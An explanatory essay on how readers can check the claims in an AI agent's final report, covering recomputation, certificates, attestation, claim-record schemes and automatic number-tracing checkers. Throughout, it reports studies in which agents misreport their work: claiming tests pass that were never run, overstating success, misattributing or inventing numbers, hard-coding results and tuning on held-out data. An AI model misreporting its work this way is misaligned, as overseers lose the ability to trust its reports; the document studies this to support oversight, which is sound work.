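# Which claims in an AI agent's output can be independently recomputed

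## What an agent's report asserts and the four ways to check it

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language and uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to choose the steps towards it. An agent can open files, run commands, search the web and edit code, and it finishes by writing a message about what it did and found. Companies now give agents work that an analyst or an engineer used to do, such as finding out why a service fails, reviewing the published research on a drug, or looking for security holes in a program. The person who asked for the work usually reads little besides the final message.

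Whether the reader can check a sentence in that message without taking the agent's word for it depends on the sentence. "The failure rate was 3.4%" and "I found no other flaws" need quite different evidence, and for some sentences nothing the agent could attach would show whether they are true.

### Why an agent's report differs from a colleague's

When a colleague hands over an analysis, the reader has probably seen their earlier work, can ask how they got a number, and knows they would be embarrassed to have made it up. With an agent, the reader has only the text, written by the same system that did the work it describes.

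*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of a coding agent's work appears in its final message. The study compared the final messages from 5,851 recorded sessions with real developers against the action logs that the surrounding software keeps automatically. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the mix of actions from the message alone, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

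Some omissions are unavoidable, because a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The claims that the summaries did include are a bigger problem. About a third of them concerned outcomes, which a list of actions rarely confirms directly. One message read "All tests pass", but the log showed text searches through the test files and no test run.

Reports leave most things out, and some of what they include is wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from the same collection of sessions with the underlying records, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also studied 339 claims that agents had conceded or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated how far the work had succeeded, sometimes alongside genuine work, so outright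 invention seems to be the smaller part of the problem. In one case, the agent merged a change, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository.

Controlled tests also found misleading reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, ended in a misleading report. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built and improved other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed to be finished. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted a partial result or a failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's admission of failure or partial success is more reliable than its claim to have finished.

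### Seven sentences about a payment service

The following report is invented. A company's payment service has begun to fail, the company asks an agent to find out why, and the agent writes:

> (a) Failed payments rose from 1.2% to 3.4% after the March release. (b) My patch fixes the fault, and all tests pass. (c) A published study found the same fault in another system. (d) An outsider can crash the parser that reads incoming payment messages. (e) I found no other flaws. (f) I did not touch customer data. (g) The March release caused the rise, so you should roll it back.

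A *claim* is an assertion in an agent's output that can be true or false on its own. The seven sentences contain more than seven claims because some sentences make more than one. In (b), all the tests could pass even if the patch fixes nothing. In (c), the study may exist but describe a different fault. Sentence (g) states a cause and recommends withdrawing the release, and a reader could accept the cause but prefer to repair the release.

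Splitting a report into separate claims matters because readers tend to trust an unchecked claim more when the one beside it has been confirmed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available checks in eight tiers, from a formal proof checker at the top to a model's opinion of its own output at the bottom, and applies the ranking to single claims rather than whole systems. When an agent schedules telescope time, for example, the follow-up observation is a strong check on its decision to observe, but hardly anything checks its reading of the resulting spectrum. The paper warns that the well-checked claim tends to "launder credibility" onto the unchecked one. The payment report carries the same risk. If the company tries (d) and the parser crashes, the agent looks competent and (e) starts to sound reassuring, even though the crash is no evidence about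 what the agent missed.

An *artifact* is a file or record, such as data, code, a log, an input or a saved page, that the agent delivers with a claim so that a stranger can check it. A *checker* is the program, person or model that takes a claim and its artifact and returns a verdict. Often the checker also needs a *specification*, the precise statement of what a program or analysis is supposed to do. Without one, "my patch fixes the fault" has no exact meaning, because nobody has written down which payments ought to succeed. The checker also needs *provenance*, the record of which inputs, steps and actors produced an output. For the 3.4%, that record would show which table and query were used and who ran the query.

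### Recomputation, replication, certificates and attestation

*Recomputation* means running the stated procedure again on the stated inputs, without the agent, and comparing the results. For (a), the agent could attach the table of transactions and its query, so that an employee can run the query and check whether it returns 1.2% and 3.4%. This catches numbers that the agent misremembered, mistyped or made up, and it usually takes little work.

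Recomputation is also easy to overrate. Suppose the agent had no access to the March transactions, made up a table of plausible ones, and ran a genuine query on it. The script would give the same result on any machine, but that would show only that the query gives 3.4% on this table, not anything about the payment service. To discover that the data was made up, the company would have to fetch the transactions from its own database. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) warn of a smaller version of this problem in *Certifying Algorithms*. Anyone checking a sorting program has to confirm that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input, which requires a copy of the input that the program could not alter.

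A flawed procedure can also produce a wrong result from accurate data. If the query counts each retry of a payment as a new failure, it will do so on every run. Running an unchanged program twice can expose a temporary hardware fault, but the second run will repeat any mistake in the program.

*Replication* means reaching the same finding with new code, new data or both. A second analyst might estimate the failure rate from the bank's settlement files with a new script. If the result is also 3.4%, the double-counting mistake could explain it only if it happened independently in both analyses. Replication takes more work than recomputation, and a mismatch is harder to interpret because the error may be in either analysis.

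Two agents that run on the same language model could write different scripts and both misread a badly named column. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), a proposal for a standard record of agents' claims, cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. New code from the same source is therefore only a partly independent check, and a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's might be.

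A *certificate* is an artifact that makes a claim easy to check without repeating the work that found it. A *witness* is a certificate that something exists. The obvious witness for claim (d) is a file that crashes the parser. The company only needs to run the parser on that file, although the agent may have tried a million malformed messages to find it.

McConnell and colleagues ruled out using a complete log of an agent's run as a certificate for its output. A checker can easily follow such a log step by step, but this shows only that the program produced the output. To conclude that the output is right, somebody still has to show that the program is right, which is the hard problem the certificate was meant to avoid. A short cryptographic proof that a stated computation took place has the same limit. At the other extreme, the check could be defined as "see whether the answer is correct".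 That needs no further argument, but it amounts to solving the original problem again.

An *attestation* is a signed statement that something happened. It proves who made the statement, not that the statement is true. For (f), the company's database server might sign a record of every table that the agent's account opened. A valid signature shows that the record came from the server and that nobody has altered it since. If the agent signs "all tests pass", the signature can be valid even if some tests fail. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, a 1997 paper about running programs from strangers, Necula called signatures a weak safeguard because they rest on personal authority, and even trusted people, and the compilers they write, make mistakes. For some claims, though, there is little choice but to rely on an attestation. Nobody can rerun past actions, so checking whether the agent opened a customer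 table last Tuesday depends on who kept the record and whether the agent could write to it.

A *hash commitment* is a short fingerprint of a document, published before the document is revealed, that lets anyone check later whether the document has changed. If the agent publishes the fingerprint of its test plan before it runs any tests, the company can later confirm that the agent didn't trim the plan to fit the results, though not that the plan was a good one.

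### What a checker has to guarantee

A checker V takes a claim c and its artifact a, and returns a verdict V(c, a) of accepted, rejected or undetermined.

- *Soundness*: for every c and a, if V(c, a) = accepted, then c is true.
- *Completeness*: for every true c of the kind that V handles, there is some artifact a for which V(c, a) = accepted.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to get alone, since a checker that never accepts anything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The check should also take much less effort than the original work, or the reader might as well have done the work. Checking a witness like the crashing file takes far less effort than finding it. A recomputation takes about as much machine time as the original, though the person saves all the hours that went into deciding what to compute.

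A check is also sound only relative to its *trusted base*, which is everything it relies on without checking. Recomputing the failure rate relies on the transaction table, the database software and the employee's laptop. Even a small check can have a large trusted base. Two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger, are enough to show that a number is missing from a sorted list. Checking them takes two look-ups, but proves nothing if the list is not sorted. Confirming the order would require a pass through the whole list, and the same pass could search for the number directly.

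Checkers need the third verdict for claims that the evidence can't settle. Yang and colleagues began with 395 disputed claims and left 56 unresolved because the surviving records did not establish the state of the work at the relevant moment. They did not treat a claim as unfaithful merely because a test was absent. With only two verdicts, a checker would have to accept or reject such claims. Accepting them would reward agents for withholding evidence, while rejecting them would mean rejecting some true claims only because they lack records.

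A claim whose certificate fails also often belongs under "undetermined". McConnell and colleagues note that when a certificate does not check out, either the answer is wrong or only the certificate is, so their user distrusts both. If the company feeds the agent's file to the parser and the parser doesn't crash, that doesn't show the parser is safe. The claim that an outsider can crash it again has no support, but it should be marked "rejected" only if evidence contradicts it.

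The artifact must also concern the same thing as the claim, and a genuine artifact can easily fail this test. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported its fix as live and "healthy" based on a genuine status message about the previous version of the software. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program file that differed from every version it had run. A fingerprint of the tested file, stored with the test result, would expose both mismatches.

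Finally, every check requires trusting the checker, which is most problematic when the checker is a language model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked one whether the session log supported each of 99 claims. The model found support for 67% of them, while a human coder found support for 36%. The model wrongly credited the agent five times as often as it wrongly faulted it, and the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Yang and colleagues designed a better detector, built on GPT-6 Astra and told which kinds of misreport to look for. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were justified. Such a detector is useful for deciding where to look, but it can't guarantee that the claims it passes are faithful, since it missed roughly one unfaithful claim in eight.

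### A certificate worked through

A standard computer science example of a good certificate comes from the problem of two-colouring a graph, which is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. The problem is to decide whether every point can be coloured red or green so that each edge joins a red point to a green one. It arises whenever things must be split into two groups and certain pairs must be kept apart, such as when dividing jobs between two machines if some jobs would interfere with each other on the same machine. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, so the user cannot tell a correct "no" from one caused by a bug.

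McConnell and colleagues use this problem to introduce *certifying algorithms*, which return a certificate with every answer. The certificate for a "yes" is the colouring itself, and for a "no" it is an odd cycle, a closed route along an odd number of edges. Colours must alternate along any route, so an odd-length route that starts on red must end on green. A closed route ends where it started, so that point would need both colours.

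The algorithm finds one certificate or the other as follows.

1. Colour any point red and put it on a to-do list.
2. Take a point off the list. Give each of its uncoloured neighbours the opposite colour, note where each got its colour from, and put those neighbours on the list. Repeat until the list is empty. (If the graph falls into separate pieces, treat each piece this way.)
3. Go through all the edges. If every edge joins red to green, output the colouring. If some edge joins two points of the same colour, follow the notes back from both points until the trails meet, and output the two trails together with that edge.

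Five jobs A, B, C, D and E form a ring, and each conflicts with its two neighbours. If A is red, B and E must be green, so C and D must be red. The edge between C and D then joins two red points. The trails from C back through B to A and from D back through E to A, together with the edge CD, make a closed route of five edges. Whenever an edge joins two points of the same colour, the closed route found this way has an odd number of edges. Colours alternate along the two trails and their end points share a colour, so the trail lengths are both even or both odd. Their sum is therefore even, and the edge joining the end points makes the total odd.

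The checker needs only the graph and the colouring or cycle it is given. Given a colouring, it looks at each edge once to confirm that the two ends have different colours. Given a cycle, it confirms that the edges exist in the original graph, form a closed route and are odd in number. Its soundness depends on a short argument: colours must alternate around a cycle, which is impossible when the number of edges is odd. Its completeness depends on the fact that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, but McConnell and colleagues stress that the user does not have to know or believe this.

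The "no" answer in the example claims that no colouring exists, which one would normally expect to establish by trying every colouring. It has a certificate that is quick to check only because of a theorem that when no colouring exists, the graph contains a cycle that proves it. Sentence (e), "I found no other flaws", is also a claim about absence, but no comparable theorem exists for payment services.

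### Where the idea came from

People have long checked answers separately from the methods that found them. Mehlhorn, who helped turn this practice into a design principle for software, traces it to the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi, who had a check for multiplications. The modern theory starts with Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Because testing covers only a few inputs and a full proof of correctness is often impractical, Blum and Kannan sought only some assurance that the program is right on the input at hand.

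UC Davis' *Lecture 10* defines a checker for a program P by two conditions. If P is correct on all inputs, the checker must pass it on every one. If P is wrong on the present input, the checker must, with very high probability, report a bug. If P is right on the present input but wrong on others, the checker may give either verdict. The checker may run P on other inputs, and related research used the same technique to correct a program's errors. For example, if an addition program is right for most pairs of numbers, one can pick a random number r and compute x + y as (x + r) + (y − r), so that the program probably never has to add a pair it gets wrong.

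Blum and Kannan mostly took programs as given and left all the work to the checker. *Proof-carrying code* moved the work to the producer. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee considered an operating system that has to run an untrusted program inside its kernel, the core where a bad instruction can corrupt everything. The receiver publishes a safety policy. From the policy and the program, the producer derives a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy, then proves the formula and ships the proof with the program. In Necula's version, the receiver derives the formula again from the code it received and checks the proof against that. Altered code usually fails this check, and if it passes, it still obeys the policy. The receiver has to trust only the policy and a short validating program, and doesn't need a signature.

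The guarantee covers only the policy. Necula's worked example is a hand-tuned routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy allows the routine to read only permitted memory and requires its result to be an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would also pass.

*Certifying algorithms* brought the idea to everyday software. Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher maintained LEDA, a large library of algorithms. A bug in its program for deciding whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines led them to conclude that such programs should justify each answer. They adopted this principle in 1995, and the name followed in 2003. By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also proved that any deterministic program can supply certificates with little extra computation, provided someone has a formal proof that the program is correct. The certificate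 then consists of the program, the proof and the record of the run. Certifying is therefore never harder than proving correctness, but they concede that this method isn't practical, since people want certificates mainly where such a proof is out of reach.

The case for trusting LEDA's checkers is that they are short. LEDA's program for one matching problem (pairing up as many points of a graph as possible) has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic (2004) examined several LEDA checkers with formal methods in *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* and found a logical error in one. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) therefore sets out two things to prove: that the checker program tests what it is supposed to test, and that passing the test implies a correct answer.

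All this works best in mathematics. A proof written in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean is a certificate, which a small program verifies step by step, regardless of who or what wrote it. But as Ding and colleagues point out, the program cannot check whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

### Four claim types against seven sentences

Most of what agents deliver is not mathematics, and Kadaboina's Pramāṇa is an attempt to bring some of the same discipline to it. The name is a Sanskrit term for a means of valid knowledge, and the scheme borrows its categories from classical Indian philosophy. Each important claim travels in a structured record that identifies who made it, when and on what ground. Anyone who holds the source can then run a verification step, which returns verified, rejected or unverifiable. There are four types of claim:

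- A *measurement* reports a value from a record. The verifier fetches the record and compares the value.
- An *inference* follows from earlier claims by a named rule. The verifier applies the rule to the premises again.
- An *analogy* asserts similarity to a known case. The verifier recomputes the similarity.
- A *citation* attributes something to a source. The verifier fetches the source and looks for the quoted passage.

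Kadaboina's main example is an insurance agent that places an applicant in a price tier. The verifier can confirm that the applicant's credit score matches the file, that the tier rule assigns that score to this tier, and that the company's policy contains the rule. Kadaboina states that the scheme does not assess whether the rule is statistically sound, which is for the regulator to decide. The scheme also does not stop an agent from planting a false source at an address it controls. The record includes a fingerprint of the source, which reveals later changes, but a source that was false from the start will still match its fingerprint.

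Measurements and citations get the same verdict every time they are checked, but inferences and analogies do so only if the check follows a fixed procedure. If a language model does the checking, a second run may disagree with the first. An analogy with no recorded similarity score counts as verified if the comparison produced any number at all, and Kadaboina advises regulated users not to accept this.

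How far would the four types get with the payment report?

| Claim | Nearest type | What verification would confirm | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Failures rose from 1.2% to 3.4% | Measurement | The figures match a stored record | Whether that record is right, if the agent computed it |
| (b) The patch works, all tests pass | Measurement and inference | A test log contains a pass; a rule leads from "pass" to "fixed" | Whether the tests pass now; whether the rule is any good |
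| (c) A study found the same fault | Citation and analogy | The passage is in the study; the similarity recomputes | Whether it is the same fault |
| (d) An outsider can crash the parser | None that fits | At most, that a record of a crash exists | Whether the input crashes the parser |
| (e) No other flaws found | None | At most, where the agent looked | What it overlooked |
| (f) Customer data untouched | Measurement | The access log has no such entry | Whether the log is complete |
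| (g) The release is to blame, roll it back | Inference | The stated rule gives this conclusion | Whether the release was the cause, and whether a rollback is wise |

Verification works best where a claim repeats something already stored in a record, as in the citation half of (c). Even (a) is awkward, because somebody has to compute the failure rate from thousands of transactions. If the agent does that, saves the result and then cites its own file as the source, verification succeeds without showing that the rate is correct. The agent would do better to present the rate as an inference, with the query as its rule and the company's transaction table as its premise, so that verifying the rate means recomputing it.

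The crash in (d) shows a small gap in the four types. They sort claims by where the agent got them, but a witness can come from anywhere. A fifth type, "run this input on this program and watch", would cover the crash and let a verifier rerun the tests in (b) instead of reading about them. An extra type would not help much with (e). The agent can attach a record of every file it opened and every attack it tried, and a verifier can confirm each entry, but the company is worried about flaws the agent missed, which would not be in the record.

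## Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it

Sentence (a) of the payment report contains two numbers, 1.2% and 3.4%. Suppose the agent hands over its working files with the report, including the output of every query it ran. An employee can then ask four different questions about the 3.4%:

1. Is it possible? If the service had handled only 50 payments since the release, the failure rate would have to be a multiple of 2%.
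2. Does it occur anywhere in the agent's outputs?
3. Does it come from the run that the sentence describes? A *run* is one execution of a program, with its own inputs, settings and outputs. One query may have covered all payments since the release and another only card payments, and 3.4% might be the answer to the wrong one.
4. Is that run a sound way to measure the failure rate?

The simplest automatic checks test only whether a number is possible or whether it appears in a run's output. Many of the wrong numbers in agents' reports would pass both tests because they are real outputs that the agent mislabeled.

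### Impossible numbers

Psychologists were checking for impossible numbers well before AI agents wrote reports. Psychology studies usually report three linked figures: a test statistic, which measures how far the data depart from what would be expected if there were no effect; its degrees of freedom, which depend on the amount of data; and a p-value, the probability of a departure at least that large if there were no effect. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as significant. The first two figures determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it without the original data.

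Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to recompute more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Statcheck converts an article to plain text, searches for results in psychology's standard format, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. For example, it accepts t(28) = 2.0 with p < .05, even though a test statistic of exactly 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = .055. The printed 2.0 could be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and 2.05 gives p = .0498.

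Half of the papers that used such tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value. One in eight contained a gross inconsistency, where the printed and recomputed values fall on opposite sides of .05. The program can't identify which of the three figures is wrong, and it skips most tables and any result in an unusual format. On 49 articles that people had searched by hand, it extracted about two-thirds of the results.

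The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") needs only a mean and a sample size. If people answer a question in whole numbers, their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by the number of people. Suppose an agent reports that 21 customers rated a service from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3.45. The ratings would have to add up to 21 × 3.45 = 72.45, but a total of 72 gives a mean of 3.43 and a total of 73 gives 3.48, so either the mean or the number of customers is wrong. Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, looked at 260 recent articles and could apply the test to 71 of them. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean.

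GRIM gets weaker as samples grow. With 100 customers or more, every mean with two decimals is possible. A payment service handles thousands of payments, so any percentage with one decimal is possible too, and the employee learns nothing when the 3.4% passes. An agent that invented all its numbers would also pass both tests if the numbers were consistent with each other, so the employee needs the agent's files to check any further.

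### What 135 agent-written papers got wrong

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, published such files for 135 scientific papers written by agents. They asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Nine agents attempted each of the 15 resulting open problems, which were in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science.

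An agent received the original paper with its code and data, plus a specification that listed all the conditions in advance. The agent had to submit a new paper, the code behind it and the logs. One condition was that every number in the new paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The agent had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched agents that stopped early, for up to five rounds.

A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged every submission four times against the scientists' criteria. No submission met them all, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity criteria, which concern whether the paper is truthful about the work. The failures overlap:

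- In 90 submissions, the paper and its code disagreed.
- In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.
- In 68, the paper described work that the agent had not done.
- In 2, the agent had typed a result into the program and presented it as computed.

A submission failed if it missed a single criterion. Even if the threshold had been 90% of the criteria, six of the nine agents would have had no passing submission. The 21 passes came from GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). The agent with the most passes ran on the same model as the judge, which is a good reason to add a second judge.

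In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. The specifications required, for example, a plan dated before the evaluation and a log for each training run. If a log is missing, nobody can trace the number that should be in it, even if the number is right.

### Misattributed numbers and invented ones

When a number contradicts the record, the agent may have reported a number that no run produced (*fabrication*), or it may have reported a real output as the result of a different experiment, measure or run (*misattribution*). Better record-keeping would prevent much misattribution but little fabrication.

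In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared 256 numbers from 18 of the submitted papers with the agents' files by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result, found 47 in the files only as something else (misattribution), and did not find 6 at all. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

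In one paper, the agent reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum computing) of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the score of the baseline it was supposed to beat. Another agent reported the result of a single run as the mean of three. The only match for an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Of the six missing numbers, some came from earlier publications and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing, without saving them, so these numbers are not clearly invented.

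The 1.57 example points to a weakness in this split. An agent's working directory contains so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by accident, and the annotators would then have labelled it "wrong source". Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data suggest how often this could happen. When they shifted reported numbers by seven units in the last digit, 88% of the shifted values still matched something in the files. Before adjustment, misattribution accounted for 47 of the 53 numbers, or 89%, so the count alone would look much the same if the agents had made up all 53. The comparison is rough, because shifted numbers lie close to real results, where the files probably contain many similar values. Cases like the baseline's fidelity also look like real mix-ups, but the count does not show that fabrication is rare.

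Evidence from finance is better on this point because the agents had to cite the source of each number, which makes an accidental match less likely. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents 540 questions about American company filings. One question was how many shares the Point72 group held in the games company Take-Two at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

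Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account", and it made up 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims. Their definitions also count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the range is 54% to 72%. On questions about group totals, about 91% of the numbers matched the cited source, but the agent described fewer than half correctly.

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar about research agents. Its automated detector found 3,964 integrity violations in 300 recorded research projects, and 57.6% of the violations were manipulated reporting or inflated contributions. These categories are much broader than misattributed numbers, but they are consistent with agents doing real work and then misdescribing it.

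### A checker that reads the labels around a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that automatically searching the agent's files for a number filters out few unsupported ones, accepting between 87% and 95% of those in their samples. They therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files. It uses no language model and gives the same result every time.

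The program first collects the paper's claims, which are all numbers with at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It ignores plain whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It stores each claim with the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, with the row label, column header and caption. It then stores every number in the result files and logs with its label and file path. It leaves out the agent's prose, notes and code, because a number in a note is not evidence that an experiment produced it. For each claim, it then takes four steps.

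1. *Value matching.* An entry in the files matches if it rounds to the claim at the claim's own precision. For a claim v with d decimals and an entry u, the condition is |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. For percentages, the program also tries 100 × u, so that 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
2. *Context score.* For each matching entry, the program counts the words that the claim's context shares with the entry's label and path. It divides this count by √(A × B), where A is the number of distinct words in the two contexts together and B is the number in the claim's context. If the claim has nine context words, the entry has four and they share three, then A is 10 and the score is 3 ÷ √90, or about 0.32. The claim gets the score of its best match. Entries from bulk data, such as long lists of raw values, don't count.
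3. *Decoy values.* A high score can be luck if a file holds many similar numbers with similar labels. The program therefore repeats the scoring for ten false versions of the claim, which it makes by moving the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. *Verdict.* The program certifies the claim if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy. If no usable entry matches the value, the claim is "untraced". If an entry matches but the claim fails either condition, it is "unattributed".

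In one paper, half-chain entropy "rises ... to 0.8749 bits". Two entries in the files match that value. The better match is 0.87487, whose label contains "half chain entropy bits", and it scores 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the program certifies the claim. In another paper, an encoder obtains a result of 0.1000. That value matches 24 entries, so a search for the value alone would accept it. But the best-scoring entry is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, and the program leaves the claim unattributed. This was a close case, since a score of 0.12 would have met the threshold. The human annotators reached the same conclusions as the program, labelling 0.8749 traceable and 0.1000 a number from the wrong source.

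### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The researchers fixed the threshold before they labelled any claims, so they could not have tuned it to the labels. The checker certified 85 of the 211 claims, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. On papers not used to develop the checker, 27 of the 29 certified claims were traceable. The context score does the most to screen out misattributed numbers. The decoys did not improve precision on the labelled claims, but they cut the share of deliberately false values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%, so they would matter more if agents began to invent results.

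The tradeoff is that the checker leaves most numbers undecided. In the papers set aside for the final test, it certified only about 23% of all claims (after adjusting for the sampling) and about a third of the traceable ones.

Across both samples, the checker did not certify 126 claims, but 80 of them were traceable. A reader who removed every uncertified number would lose those 80 supported numbers along with 46 unsupported ones. In the final test, 57% of the uncertified numbers were traceable, compared with roughly two-thirds of all numbers, so failing the check is only weak evidence against a number.

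Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13 of them, the checker found the right entry but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words reduced the overlap. Six came from dense grids of similar results, where the decoys scored as well as the real value. In the other 18 cases, another entry, most often a log line or one with a vague label, outscored the right one. These misses are not evidence that the agent did anything wrong, so "unattributed" and "untraced" both mean "undetermined", and this checker never rejects anything.

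A faulty checker can also make an agent look worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues at first found that 70.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers referred to the right thing. After they fixed 18 kinds of error in their scoring program, the figure for the same answers rose to 93.8%.

### A model as verifier and a second judge

A language model can also do this labelling, but less conservatively. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the written labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to label each number. The comparison covers 129 labelled claims not used for tuning. Certified claims are over-represented in this sample, so the checker finds a larger share of the traceable numbers than it would in a whole paper.

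| Method | Claims accepted | Of those, traceable | Share of traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and model both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Over all 211 claims, the model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers and the checker accepted 7. But the model accepted far more claims of every kind, and in the table a number the model accepts is about as likely to be traceable as one the checker accepts. The checker's advantages are that it takes almost no compute to rerun and shows which entry it relied on. Accepting only the numbers that both accept works better than using either alone, probably because they make different mistakes. The model can then sort the remaining numbers for human review.

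The verdict on whole papers also depends on who judges them. Lee and colleagues' model judge agreed with the scientists on all 41 of their judgements about whether a follow-up had met its goal. But the scientists were not asked to check the papers' integrity, so the figure of 114 failures comes from the model alone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same criteria, and it passed 12 on integrity, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra.

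Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) last. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which include itself, but the sample is too small to show favouritism. Nobody has established which judge was more accurate. It is fairly safe to conclude that most of these papers had integrity problems, but the exact pass rate depends on the judge.

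A judge that reads whole papers may also check only a few numbers in each. For the eight Claude Opus 5.5 papers that the checker could process, the judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave credit for an average of 93% of the integrity criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers. An average of 2.4 criteria per paper concerned tracing numbers, so the judge may have looked mainly at headline results, which the agent reported correctly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

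They are more confident in concluding that the two OpenAI agents' numbers really are more traceable than those of the other seven agents. The checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven. They argue that the checker is not biased towards any agent's files, because among traceable numbers in the labelled samples it certified about half for Sol and about half for the others. However, they had deliberately drawn about 40% of each paper's sample from numbers that the checker had certified, which makes those two shares more similar. Some of the gap between agents could therefore come from how clearly each one labelled its files.

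### What an agent could attach to a number

Most of this tracing is necessary only because the papers don't record where their numbers came from. For the 3.4%, the agent could attach a short record with the unrounded value, the rounding rule, the output file and field that contain it, the query, and the dates and kinds of payment it covered. The employee could then check the reported figure against one line of that file.

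*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical paper, has a table published with its code that gives the source field and rounding rule for many of its numbers. The program that prints the results also prints fingerprints of the files it reads. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose that research agents produce such records as they work. In their example, an agent writes that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The claim gets its own entry, linked to the exact row of the experiment log. A verifier reads that row, finds a smaller gain and marks the claim "unsupported". A reviewer can then list all such claims without reading the whole log. They have not yet tested a checker based on this design.

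A pointer to a stored value only helps if the value is already in a file. *PaperAnchor* (2026) studies agents that write new analyses while they work on a paper. Comparing these agents' printed numbers with stored values flagged correct work and missed the errors. Rerunning the calculation the agent supplied with each number caught nearly all the errors. It missed those where the agent had supplied the calculation for a neighbouring quantity, which is misattribution again. An audit by a strong language model caught those, but it missed some rounding errors and failed to list some of the numbers.

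### Sound experiments and honest files

The evidence for the checker is still limited. The final test covered 60 real claims from eight papers, all from one benchmark of computational science. Both annotators belonged to the research team. When one of them relabelled 20 claims without seeing the earlier labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source", so the 92% figure may be slightly too high. The checker also needs papers in LaTeX (a typesetting format that programs can read easily) and results in plain data files. It gave no result for 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too large.

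Even when a number traces perfectly to its run, the experiment itself may be flawed. Lee and colleagues' judge found 23 submissions in which the agent had used held-out data during development. Held-out data are the examples that researchers set aside to test a finished method, and a method tuned on them will get an inflated score. That score can still be in the right file under the right label, so the checker would certify it. Likewise, a payment total can be traced correctly to a query that double-counts retries.

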